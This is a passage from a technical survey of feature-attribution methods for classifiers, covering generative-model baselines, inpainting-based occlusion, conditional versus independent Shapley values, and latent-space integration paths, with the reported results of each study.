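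In one of Sobieski and Biecek's examples, the map emphasises the teeth and the tip of the nose and nearly ignores a changed hair clip. But their numerical evaluation measures only how concise the maps are compared with raw differences. Someone who has the gradients would be safer using the last image on the path as a baseline and running ordinary IG from it to the real input.

### Adding noise and removing it towards "healthy"

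Geiger and colleagues' second generator is a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. During training, the model receives scans with varying amounts of noise, along with their class labels, and learns to predict the noise. The label is missing in a tenth of cases, so the model also learns to predict noise without it.

To make a baseline, they first add noise to the patient's scan:

x_t = √ā_t × x + √(1 − ā_t) × ε

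Here ε is random noise, and ā_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step t increases. They stop partway, at 70% of the full number of steps for manometry and brain scans and at 20% for chest X-rays. More noise erases more of the disease, but it also erases more of the patient's anatomy. They then remove the noise in steps, using this estimate of it at each step:

ε̂ = ε(x_t, no label) + s × [ε(x_t, healthy) − ε(x_t, no label)]

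The bracketed term is the difference that the label "healthy" makes to the prediction. With s = 1 the model uses the label as is, and larger values exaggerate its effect. Geiger and colleagues set s to 15 for manometry and 7 for the other two datasets. This technique is called classifier-free guidance because it steers the image without a classifier.

Finally, they blend the result with the original scan, keeping the regions that changed strongly and pulling the rest back towards the input. This suppresses small, diffuse errors, which remain in the VAE baselines. Comparing the two generators therefore also means comparing baselines with and without this blending, which one could apply to a VAE too.

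None of these steps uses the classifier, so the method avoids the circularity of a latent search. But, as with a VAE trained only on healthy scans, the classifier may not score the result as healthy. The model also learns what "healthy" means from the dataset's labels, so if one hospital's stamp appears only on diseased scans, the model may remove the stamp along with the disease. IG could then reveal whether the classifier relies on the stamp.

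The revised paper gives these results for single baselines, with the best hand-picked baseline or Expected Gradients for comparison:

| | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution outside the region, best standard baseline | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Attribution outside the region, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Attribution outside the region, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
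| Area under precision–recall curve, VAE | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Area under precision–recall curve, diffusion | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Training time, VAE (minutes) | 33 | 65 | 28 |
| Training time, diffusion (minutes) | 683 | 2,437 | 748 |
| Time per baseline, VAE (seconds) | 2.44 | 0.06 | 2.15 |
| Time per baseline, diffusion (seconds) | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

The diffusion model does better on chest X-rays, where the VAE's counterfactuals were weakest, and the VAE does better on manometry. On brain scans they are about equal. The manometry gap is large on the precision–recall measure, where the diffusion baseline scores 0.23, about the same as Expected Gradients with random healthy recordings (0.24).

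These differences were small, but the diffusion model took 20 to 37 times as long to train as the VAE. It also used images of 128 × 128 pixels, a sixteenth as many as the VAE's 512 × 512, so the gap in training time would be larger at equal resolution. Generating a single baseline was faster with the diffusion model on two datasets because it needs no search. For 50 baselines, however, the model has to repeat the denoising 50 times, which took 32 seconds for a manometry recording, compared with 2.5 seconds for the VAE. Averaging over 50 diffusion baselines barely changed the share of attribution outside the region, so one is probably enough.

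### Counterfactual baselines without a generator

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, make a counterfactual baseline from the classifier alone. They pick a reference image from another class and change the input's pixels by gradient descent until the classifier's internal representation of it, the activations just before the output layer, resembles that of the reference:

minimise over δ: ‖h(x + δ) − h(reference)‖²

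Here h is the representation and δ is the change to the input. The final image is the baseline, and the intermediate images form the integration path. In practice, the attributions are averaged over several references.

The optimisation is the same as in a standard adversarial attack, except that attacks keep δ too small to notice. Zhuo and Ge say that their baseline stays on the data manifold, but no term in the objective keeps it there. Sundararajan and colleagues warned about this kind of baseline.

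Even so, it did well in Zhuo and Ge's own tests. On ImageNet, its area under the ROC curve for locating the outlined object was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for Expected Gradients and 0.54 for IG with a black baseline. An ablation on maps of faulty silicon wafers suggests that the baseline matters more than the path for localisation. With a straight-line path, the area was 0.73 with a black baseline, 0.81 with training images and 0.845 with the new baseline. Adding the new path raised it only to 0.849, but improved the insertion score from 0.84 to 0.90.

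Geiger and colleagues got very different results when they ran IG² on their medical data. The share of attribution outside the diseased region was 0.88 on manometry, 0.96 on chest X-rays and 0.91 on brain scans, worse than with a black baseline on all three. They were testing a competing method and may have used settings that didn't suit it. It is also plausible that an attack-like search spreads its changes over whatever pixels the classifier is sensitive to. That would do less harm when the object fills much of a photograph than when a lesion fills a small part of a scan.

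Counterfactual-Integrated Gradients, which Duell, Seisenberger and Fan proposed in 2023, applies IG with counterfactual baselines to tables of medical records. According to Geiger and colleagues, Duell and colleagues treat the counterfactual as given and don't compare it with other baselines. In image tests by Geiger and colleagues, the method left 0.81, 0.90 and 0.72 of the attribution outside the region on the same three datasets. It did better than IG² each time and worse than the VAE and the diffusion model.

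### Attributing the change to descriptors

Even a perfect baseline produces a heatmap of pixels, and a heatmap can't easily express a change such as "looks older". Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe the change in words instead. They find the counterfactual by moving the latent code of a GAN until the classifier's output reaches a target, with no similarity term, much as Geiger and colleagues do with a VAE. They then measure how much each of a list of descriptors, such as "wearing lipstick", has changed:

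score for descriptor a = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / range of a

Here gₐ is a separate model that predicts the descriptor. If the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, lipstick scores −0.7. For these models, Goldwasser and Hooker fitted logistic regressions to the latent codes of 10,000 labelled celebrity photographs, which takes little compute. Averaged over 100 counterfactuals, the scores linked three classifiers' predictions of youth, attractiveness and femininity with make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows.

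These scores don't add up to the change in the classifier's output or use the classifier's gradients. The classifier affects them only by guiding the search. If the GAN tends to remove earrings whenever it makes a face more masculine, earrings will get a high score even if the classifier ignores them. IG would give the earring pixels no attribution in that case.

The list of descriptors also has to include whatever the counterfactual changed. In one example, the counterfactual for a gender classifier cut off the person's hair below the ears. The dataset has no label for hair length, so the change didn't appear in the scores. In other examples, "wavy hair" scored highly, probably because it was the closest available label.

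## Filling in removed features with a conditional generative model

The baselines described so far replace the whole input, but other attribution methods remove only some features. Occlusion methods, for example, cover one region of an image at a time and record how far the classifier's score falls. The classifier still needs a value for every covered pixel. A conditional generative model can supply values that fit the rest of the image, because it learns how probable different fillings are given the visible pixels.

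The score without a region r is then an average over possible fillings:

score without r = average of f(visible pixels, filling), with the filling drawn from p(region r | visible pixels)

In practice, one samples a few fillings for the removed region, runs the classifier on each completed image and averages the scores. The region's attribution is the original image's score minus this average.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, show why simpler fillings can mislead. Their classifier assigns a probability of 0.832 to the correct class for a photograph of a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowers this to 0.391, as one might expect. Greying out pieces of the background lowers it to 0.003 even though the car is still there, apparently because the classifier is reacting to the grey shapes.

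### Finding the smallest sufficient region

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, look for the smallest part of an image that keeps the classifier's score high when a generator fills in everything else. They give each pixel a probability of being kept, starting at 0.5, and repeat four steps:

1. Choose at random which pixels to keep, using the current probabilities.
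2. Fill in the other pixels with the generator, given the ones kept.
3. Compute the classifier's log-odds for the class on the completed image.
4. Adjust the probabilities to raise the log-odds while keeping fewer pixels.

After 300 rounds, which take about a minute on one graphics card, the probabilities serve as the attribution map. Unlike IG attributions, they don't add up to a change in the classifier's output.

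Chang and colleagues compared six ways of filling in removed pixels on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Three are hand-picked: the mean colour, a blurred copy and random colours. The fourth averages nearby visible pixels. The last two are a VAE built for completing images and a GAN trained to fill holes in photographs.

For each map, they drew a box around the highlighted pixels. The localisation error is the share of images in which this box doesn't sufficiently overlap a box that people drew around the object. For the saliency metric, they cropped the image to the box, enlarged the crop and classified it. The metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the image minus the logarithm of the classifier's probability, so a small box whose crop still gets a high probability has a low score. Lower is better on both measures.

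| Filling | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blurred copy | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| VAE | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |
| No map, just a central box covering half the image | 0.414 | 46.9% |

On the saliency metric, the VAE beats the hand-picked fillings but does slightly worse than a central box that ignores the classifier, while the GAN does much better than the VAE. On localisation, the VAE is about level with random colours and the GAN is worst. Chang and colleagues argue that their method marks only the pixels the classifier needs, so its maps shouldn't match large boxes around whole objects. That is a fair defence of the GAN, but it also makes localisation a weak test of any of these fillings.

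The VAE had another problem besides blur. Chang and colleagues filled regions with its mean output, which worked better for them than random samples. But the classifier's score on the average filling can differ from its average score over fillings. Suppose a hidden pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the classifier's score is f(x) = 4(x − ½)². Both values score 1, so the average score is 1, but the mean filling, ½, scores 0.

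In another test, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with GAN fillings and counted how many it took to bring the log-odds down. Maps made with the VAE or the GAN needed fewer pixels than maps made with hand-picked fillings. Using GAN fillings in the test gave the GAN maps an advantage that the VAE maps didn't have.

The GAN accounts for only part of the success of Chang and colleagues' method. They also tested the GAN in an older mask-search method, whose best saliency metric on 1,000 images was 0.535 with the GAN and 0.912 with random colours (lower is better). Their own search scored 0.763 with blurred fillings and −0.092 with the GAN.

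### Inpainting in existing occlusion methods

Agarwal and Nguyen used the same GAN, which they call an inpainter, to replace the usual filling in three established methods. The sliding patch moves a grey square across the image. LIME greys out random groups of superpixels, which are small patches of similar pixels, and estimates how much each one contributes to the score. Meaningful Perturbation looks for the smallest region that removes the class when blurred. Agarwal and Nguyen first simplified this third method, because its settings affected the result too strongly. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier got right, they found (lower is better throughout):

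| Method | Localisation error, usual filling | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion score, usual filling | Deletion score, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Simplified Meaningful Perturbation | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Inpainting helps slightly in every row. For comparison, a random map has a deletion score of 0.208. The original Meaningful Perturbation has a localisation error of 29.4%, so most of that method's gain in localisation comes from simplifying the search. The deletion scores are better evidence because that test blanks pixels out instead of inpainting them, which gives the inpainter no advantage.

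Agarwal and Nguyen also found that the classifier assigned about a fifth of LIME's greyed-out images to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-wood. Greyed-out images often score near zero whichever superpixels are missing, and LIME's maps can then change with the random seed. Inpainting made the maps more consistent on average, but grey filling gave more consistent maps for many pictures of birds and medium-sized objects. With the sliding patch, covering a spot outside the object changed the probability by an average of 0.09 when the patch was grey and 0.04 when it was inpainted.

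Realistic fillings can remove less evidence than unrealistic ones. Agarwal and Nguyen filled in the bird in 1,000 photographs and measured how often a classifier still identified the species. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the originals, 26.4% when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was filled with grey, 8.9% when it was inpainted and 4.4% when it was replaced with noise. The reason to prefer inpainting to noise is therefore its realism.

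Unlike Chang and colleagues, Agarwal and Nguyen prefer to search for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score. Chang and colleagues had also tried this, but found more artefacts. They suspect that the goal is too easy, because raising the score of any of the 999 other classes achieves it, as in an adversarial attack. Agarwal and Nguyen prefer it because their inpainter learned to fill holes from the surroundings. When it has to generate a whole background around a bird, it adds feathers and beaks.

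Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainted version of Meaningful Perturbation has a lower localisation error than Chang and colleagues' method (24.0% against 27.9%), but the two methods also search differently, so the comparison doesn't show which goal is better. Chang and colleagues reported an error of 57.0% for their method in their own test. Agarwal and Nguyen tuned the threshold for drawing boxes on separate images, which probably explains much of the difference between the 27.9% and 57.0% results.

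Removing regions is less useful when the classifier predicts that something is absent. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that a scan classified as tumour-free has no tumour to mask, so a counterfactual version of the whole image is more informative.

### Shapley values

Conditional filling can understate the importance of redundant evidence. If a patch hides the middle of a freight car, the inpainter completes the car from its two ends and the classifier's score barely falls. If the same happens with every other patch, no part of the car gets much credit. Shapley values avoid this by removing features in every possible combination.

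Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. For a classifier, the features are the members. Let v(S) be the classifier's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. Features become known one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in v when its turn comes. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. With n features, that is

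φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The values add up to v(all features) − v(no features), so they satisfy completeness.

A single baseline is enough to define v. Known features keep their values, and the others take the baseline's. For f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0.8, 0.2), the output is 0.16 with neither feature known, 0.2 with only x₁, 0.8 with only x₂ and 1 with both. Adding x₁ raises the output by 0.04 when x₂ is unknown and by 0.2 when it is known, so the credit to x₁ is the average, 0.12. Adding x₂ raises it by 0.64 or 0.8, so the credit to x₂ is 0.72. IG gave the same credits for this baseline, though the two methods don't always agree.

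Most implementations average over many replacements, and there are two main ways to choose them. For a set S of known features:

- independent replacement: v(S) = average of f(known features, replacements), with the replacements taken from random members of the dataset
- conditional replacement: v(S) = average of f(known features, replacements), with the replacements drawn from p(other features | known features)

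Independent replacement is also called "interventional", "marginal" or "off-manifold", and conditional replacement is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". With either method, the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the data, the same total as for Expected Gradients.

Independent replacement needs no generative model, but it can combine one person's age of five with another's height of 1.9 metres. Conditional replacement avoids such combinations if the model of the data is good. However, every set of known features has its own conditional distribution. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so training a separate model for each subset soon becomes impractical.

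### A VAE that accepts any subset

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, get all these distributions from a single network, the VAE with arbitrary conditioning, which Ivanov and colleagues had designed for filling gaps in incomplete data. It has two encoders. The full encoder receives the whole training example, and the masked encoder receives only the features left visible. During training, the program hides a random subset of each example and minimises, on average over codes z drawn from the full encoder,

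loss = −log p(hidden features | z, visible features) + KL(full encoder's distribution ‖ masked encoder's distribution)

The first term trains the decoder to make the hidden values probable. The second term brings the masked encoder's codes close to those of the full encoder. The masked encoder replaces the fixed prior of an ordinary VAE, so the distribution of codes depends on the visible values.

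The full encoder isn't needed after training. To estimate v(S) for an input, one then:

1. gives the features in S to the masked encoder, which returns a distribution over codes
2. draws a code from this distribution
3. decodes it, together with the features in S, into a distribution for each missing feature
4. draws the missing values and runs the classifier on the completed input
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 and averages the outputs

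Olsen and colleagues used 250 repetitions. Drawing random values in step 4 avoids the mean-filling problem described above. The decoder handles both categories and numbers.

They tested the VAE on simulated data, for which they could calculate the exact conditional distributions and so the correct Shapley values. In one set of simulations, two categorical and two continuous features all had the same correlation before they converted two of them into categories. The table gives the average error in the Shapley values with 1,000 training examples:

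| Replacement | Correlation 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.029 | 0.081 | 0.220 | 0.354 | 0.648 |
| Conditional, from decision trees | 0.032 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.115 | 0.095 |
| Conditional, from the VAE | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.063 |

The VAE's error hardly depends on the correlation between features, so it is the best choice when features are strongly related and the worst when they are unrelated. With unrelated features, the VAE has no relationship to learn and only adds noise.

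With ten continuous features and 1,000 training examples, the VAE's error was 0.029, compared with 0.038 for a multivariate normal distribution and 0.108 for independent replacement. The VAE needs more data as the number of features grows. With 250 features, its error was higher than the normal distribution's at 10,000 examples (0.184 against 0.161) but lower at 25,000 (0.147 against 0.166). For these 250-feature results, the VAE was trained only on the subsets the Shapley calculation would use. Without this restriction, its error at 25,000 examples was 0.689.

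The VAE's computing time was moderate. Explaining 500 predictions with 100 mixed features took 99 minutes with independent replacement, 276 with the VAE and 2,385 with decision trees. Training took only ten of the VAE's 276 minutes.

Olsen and colleagues define the correct answer as the Shapley values computed with conditional replacement, so these simulations test how well each method estimates those values, not whether conditional replacement is the right definition.

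### A VAE against a direct estimate

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, built a similar VAE with a masked encoder and compared it with a simpler alternative, a surrogate network trained to predict the classifier's output from the visible features without generating the missing ones. The surrogate's prediction is the estimate of v(S).

They measured the squared difference between the classifier's output on the full input and an estimate of that output from only some of the features, averaged over inputs and feature subsets. This error can't reach zero, because part of an input doesn't determine the output, but it would be as small as possible if the removed features were drawn from their true distribution given the remaining ones.

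| Data | Independent replacement | VAE | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census records | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The drug survey has only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436. The VAE closes about half the gap between the error of independent replacement and this minimum, and the surrogate closes nearly all of it. The surrogate also needs about a tenth as many runs of the classifier and varies less between training runs.

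The generative model is therefore the weaker tool for someone who only wants conditional Shapley values for one classifier. But it works for any classifier on the same data, and people can look at the features it fills in to check whether they make sense.

### Credit for a feature the classifier ignores

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two kinds of replacement as controversial. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example of why the choice matters. The classifier is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, which is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the two features is 0.5.

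| | Conditional replacement | Independent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| v with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| v with only x₂ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| v with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Credit to x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

The methods differ only in the third row. With conditional replacement, knowing that x₂ is 1 means that x₁ must be 1 too, so the output is certain. If x₂ becomes known first, it gets the whole 0.5 and x₁ adds nothing. In the other order x₁ gets the 0.5. On average each receives half the credit, although changing x₂ alone would never change the output. (Conditional occlusion does even worse, because removing either feature on its own changes nothing, and so both get zero.)

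#### The case for independent replacement

Janzing and colleagues argue that attribution should measure the causal effect of a classifier's inputs on its output. Age and blood pressure may be related in people, but a program can feed the classifier any combination of the two. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set its value and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. This breaks the input's usual correlations with the others, as in a controlled experiment.

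The theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, required conditional replacement, but the software used independent replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think independent replacement is the correct method, and that trying to improve it by modelling the correlations is a mistake.

They tested this on linear models, where they took the correct attribution to be the feature's weight times its distance from the mean. Independent replacement came much closer to this value than conditional replacement did, on both simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. But for a linear model, independent replacement produces exactly this formula, so the test was bound to favour it. The simulations by Olsen and colleagues favour conditional replacement for a similar reason.

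#### The case for conditional replacement

Frye and colleagues start from the fact that many different formulas give the same outputs on all real data. In the example, f = x₁ and f = x₂ match on every real input. Independent replacement still gives all the credit to x₁ for the first formula and to x₂ for the second, while conditional replacement gives both formulas the same explanation.

This matters if x₁ is a person's sex and x₂ is something that reveals it. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the entry for sex changed. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people. The measured importance of sex fell to zero with independent replacement but stayed about the same with conditional replacement. A company could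 use this kind of retraining to hide discrimination from an auditor who relies on independent replacement.

Frye and colleagues' other main argument is that classifiers behave unpredictably on impossible inputs. They generated data with 20 features that normally all lie near 0 or all near 1. In the outliers, the first five features were near the opposite value, so a correct explanation should rank those five highest. The outlier detector found every outlier. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations still ranked the wrong features highest when there was hardly any noise, and two thirds did at the highest noise level, because mixing features from the two groups had created new outliers. Conditional replacement made far fewer mistakes, but the test used the exact conditional distributions, which a VAE can only approximate.

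#### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on what the user wants to learn. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model works. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response uses the model only to find those genes.

For the first case, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default. They then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent replacement, since conditional replacement had spread credit to features the model didn't use. This result was expected because changing features one at a time is itself a form of independent replacement, but that is also the kind of change the applicant was asking about.

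For the second, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model was a lasso regression, which tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. Conditional replacement spread credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40 genes. An elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes, worked about as well with independent replacement. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

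Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. This seems right for a loan model, whose inputs can be changed separately. The conclusion is harder to apply to image classifiers, because replacing pixels independently produces static, which is far off-manifold. Conditional filling is easier to defend for images, provided users remember that some of the credit may reflect correlations the generator learned rather than anything the classifier uses.

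Another proposal, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), uses knowledge of what causes what. Changing a feature affects the features it causes, but not the features that cause it. In the copy example, if x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ also sets x₁, and x₂ gets half the credit. If x₁ causes x₂, or a third factor causes both, x₂ gets none. The drawback is that users must know the causal structure, and nobody knows it for the pixels of an image.

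### Shapley values for generated attributes

Both kinds of replacement give the same result when features are independent, so the dispute no longer matters in that case. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest describing inputs by their underlying independent factors. A generator's latent code is one candidate. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) uses the GAN StyleGAN2 to turn radar images into latent codes before computing Shapley values. But latent coordinates aren't guaranteed to be independent, and they seldom have an obvious meaning.

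Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models*, use named attributes instead. They trained a network to shift a face's StyleGAN2 code to raise or lower five attributes: youth, heavy make-up, blond hair, baldness and maleness. The original face has none of these attributes changed, and a counterfactual face has all five changed. For any set in between, the generator makes a face with only those attributes changed. Every set thus has a complete image, and 32 faces are enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly.

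In one example, a classifier's attractiveness score fell from 0.73 for the original face to 0.12 for the counterfactual. Increased baldness accounted for −0.34 and reduced youth for −0.28. Less make-up and less blond hair contributed −0.02 and −0.03, and increased maleness contributed +0.07. Apart from rounding, these contributions add up to the change in the score, which isn't true of Goldwasser and Hooker's descriptor scores.

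The attributes still aren't independent. If the generator also makes a face look older when it removes the hair, the explanation attributes the effect of apparent age to baldness. Lahiri and colleagues hope to prevent such side effects by adding a causal graph. They report attributions for only four faces and don't test whether the attributions are faithful to the classifier.

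## Integration paths through the latent space

A generative model can supply the path as well as the baseline. IG takes gradients along the line from baseline to input, so a realistic baseline is of limited use if the images in between are unrealistic. Enhanced Integrated Gradients introduced paths through an autoencoder's latent space for this reason, and later methods changed those paths.

A straight line between two realistic points can leave the data manifold. Suppose, for example, that real data have two features and always lie on a circle of radius 1. If two data points are an angle θ apart, the midpoint of the line between them is cos(θ/2) from the centre, so it lies 1 − cos(θ/2) inside the circle. This gap is 0.29 for points 90 degrees apart but only 0.004 for points 10 degrees apart. A ninefold smaller angle makes the gap almost 80 times smaller because, over short distances, the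 gap grows with the square of the distance between the points.

A curved path is therefore less necessary for a nearby counterfactual baseline than for a black image or another patient's scan. Halfway along a straight path from a brain scan to the same scan without its tumour, the skull and the folds of the cortex are unchanged, and only the tumour is half faded. Real scans may not contain half-faded tumours, so some departure from the manifold remains, but it is much smaller than when two people's scans are superimposed.

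### Straight lines and shortest curves

The simplest latent path is the straight line between the baseline's code and the input's code. But which path is straight depends on the latent coordinates, which are an arbitrary result of training. Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, gives an example in which every code is rotated about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged, so a decoder that first undoes the rotation gives an equally good VAE. But a straight line in the first latent space becomes a curve in the second. Two equally good VAEs could therefore give different straight paths, and different attributions, for the same pair of images.

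Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, avoid this arbitrariness by measuring distance in the decoded images. If J is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent coordinate, a small change δ in the code changes the image by about Jδ. The squared size of that change is

‖D(z + δ) − D(z)‖² ≈ δᵀ G(z) δ, with G(z) = JᵀJ

The matrix G(z) is the metric that the decoder induces on latent space. It gives the cost of a small step in each direction from z, and adding up the steps gives the length of a curve:

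length = ∫₀¹ √(z′(t)ᵀ G(z(t)) z′(t)) dt

where z′(t) is the velocity of the code. The shortest curve between two codes, called a geodesic, is the one whose decoded images change least in total. Swirling the latent space changes the codes but not the decoded images, so the shortest curve stays the same.

To find it, Zaher and colleagues adapt an algorithm by Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*. They start with evenly spaced codes z₀ to z_T on the straight latent line, keep the two ends fixed, and move the others by gradient descent to reduce

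energy = (T/2) × Σᵢ ‖D(zᵢ₊₁) − D(zᵢ)‖²

Each step moves a latent code so that its image comes closer to the midpoint of its two neighbours' images, as far as the decoder allows. Squaring the distances between neighbouring images also spreads the images evenly along the curve. Shao and colleagues had used the encoder's derivatives to save time. Zaher and colleagues use the decoder's derivatives, which they found crucial for accurate curves, and run up to 300 rounds. They then integrate the classifier's gradients along the decoded curve, multiplying each gradient by the pixel's movement at that point. The attributions therefore add up to the difference in the classifier's output between the two decoded endpoints.

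However, the shortest curve doesn't necessarily pass through realistic images. For example, a decoder might turn a code (r, a) into the point at distance r from the centre and angle a, with all the real data on the circle r = 1. The straight latent path between the data points at 0 and 90 degrees keeps r at 1, so it follows the circle and stays realistic, with a length of 1.57. The shortest curve is the straight line between the two decoded points, which has a length of 1.41 but passes up to 0.29 inside the circle, away from the data.

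Hauberg found the same problem with maps learned from data. He placed points on a circle, embedded them in 1,000 dimensions, and fitted smooth functions from a two-dimensional latent space to the data. With one function, the shortest curves ran almost straight across the empty middle. Another function returned nearly the same output everywhere far from the data, so crossing those regions added almost no length, and the shortest curves detoured through them. Only a probabilistic model, which becomes less certain away from the data, produced curves that followed the circle. *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) proposes a metric for VAEs that includes this uncertainty, and *Geometrically Enriched Latent Spaces* (2020) explains that a generator can't capture the shape of the data manifold without the uncertainty term.

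The metric in Manifold Integrated Gradients has no uncertainty term. The shortest path between two images in pixel distance is the cross-fade that IG already uses, and the latent curve differs from it only because the decoder cannot produce a cross-fade. A very flexible decoder could therefore produce the images the method was meant to avoid.

The difference between straight and shortest latent paths may also be small in practice. Shao and colleagues trained VAEs on photographs of faces and house numbers and found surprisingly little curvature, so straight latent lines decoded to nearly the shortest curves. Zaher and colleagues show one image for which the two kinds of path give similar attribution maps, and they also explain this by low curvature.

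### What Manifold Integrated Gradients achieved

Zaher and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 37 breeds of pet and 102 kinds of flower. Their VAE compresses each 192 × 192 colour image, which has 110,592 values, into a code of 9,216 numbers. To reduce blur, they added a loss that compares images by the features another network extracts from them. They kept the usual plain black and white baselines, so the method changes only the path. The VAE couldn't reproduce these baselines at first, so they added plain black and white images to its training data. The decoder can now reproduce them accurately, but the path from a baseline to a photograph of a dog still passes through codes for which there may be no training images.

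The two reported measures are maximum sensitivity and infidelity, and lower values are better for both. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution map when the input changes slightly. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output that the map predicts for a perturbation and the actual change.

| Method | Sensitivity, pets | Infidelity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
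|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Blur IG, which follows a path of less and less blurred images | 0.75 | 6.41 | 0.67 | 12.19 |
| Smooth IG, averaged over noisy copies of the input | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold IG | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

Low sensitivity alone would be weak evidence, since a map that never changes has a sensitivity of zero. Infidelity also falls, which is stronger evidence. But Zaher and colleagues trained the classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions rather than the original photographs, so the classifiers could not have learned to rely on details the VAE discards. Most people who want an explanation already have a classifier trained on real images, which may rely on those details.

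The table also leaves out the straight latent path, which appears only in the visual comparisons, so the table can't show whether the improvement comes from the shortest curve or simply from working in latent space.

#### Attacks on attributions

An attacker can change an image imperceptibly so that the classifier's output stays the same while its attribution map comes to resemble the map of an unrelated image. The attack searches for an altered image x̃ that minimises

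‖map(x̃) − target map‖² + γ (f(x̃) − f(x))²

where γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. Zaher and colleagues attacked IG in this way, then compared each method's maps before and after the attack. On a scale where 1 means identical, IG scored between 0.35 and 0.48 across the two datasets and three classifiers, Smooth IG between 0.52 and 0.69, and Manifold IG between 0.71 and 0.91.

IG was affected most, as expected, because the attacks targeted its straight-line path. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks could target the latent path too, which an attacker who knew about the VAE could do by differentiating through it. Their result shows that attacks designed for IG transfer poorly to Manifold IG. Part of the protection may come from the encoder, which discards much of a faint perturbation before the path begins. A straight latent path would also have that part of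 the protection.

### Credit for features that don't change

Kavak and Wachinger point out that an unrestricted curved path, unlike the straight path of ordinary IG, can give attribution to a feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input, because the feature's value may change along the path and then return.

For example, let f = x₁·x₂, with the baseline at (0, 0.5) and the input at (1, 0.5). On the straight line, x₁ gets the whole difference of 0.5. Now suppose the path bends, with x₁ = t and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.6t(1 − t), so that x₂ rises to 0.65 halfway and then returns to 0.5. Integrating along this path gives 0.6 to x₁ and −0.1 to x₂. The total is still 0.5, but x₂ has a negative attribution even though its value is the same in the baseline and the input.

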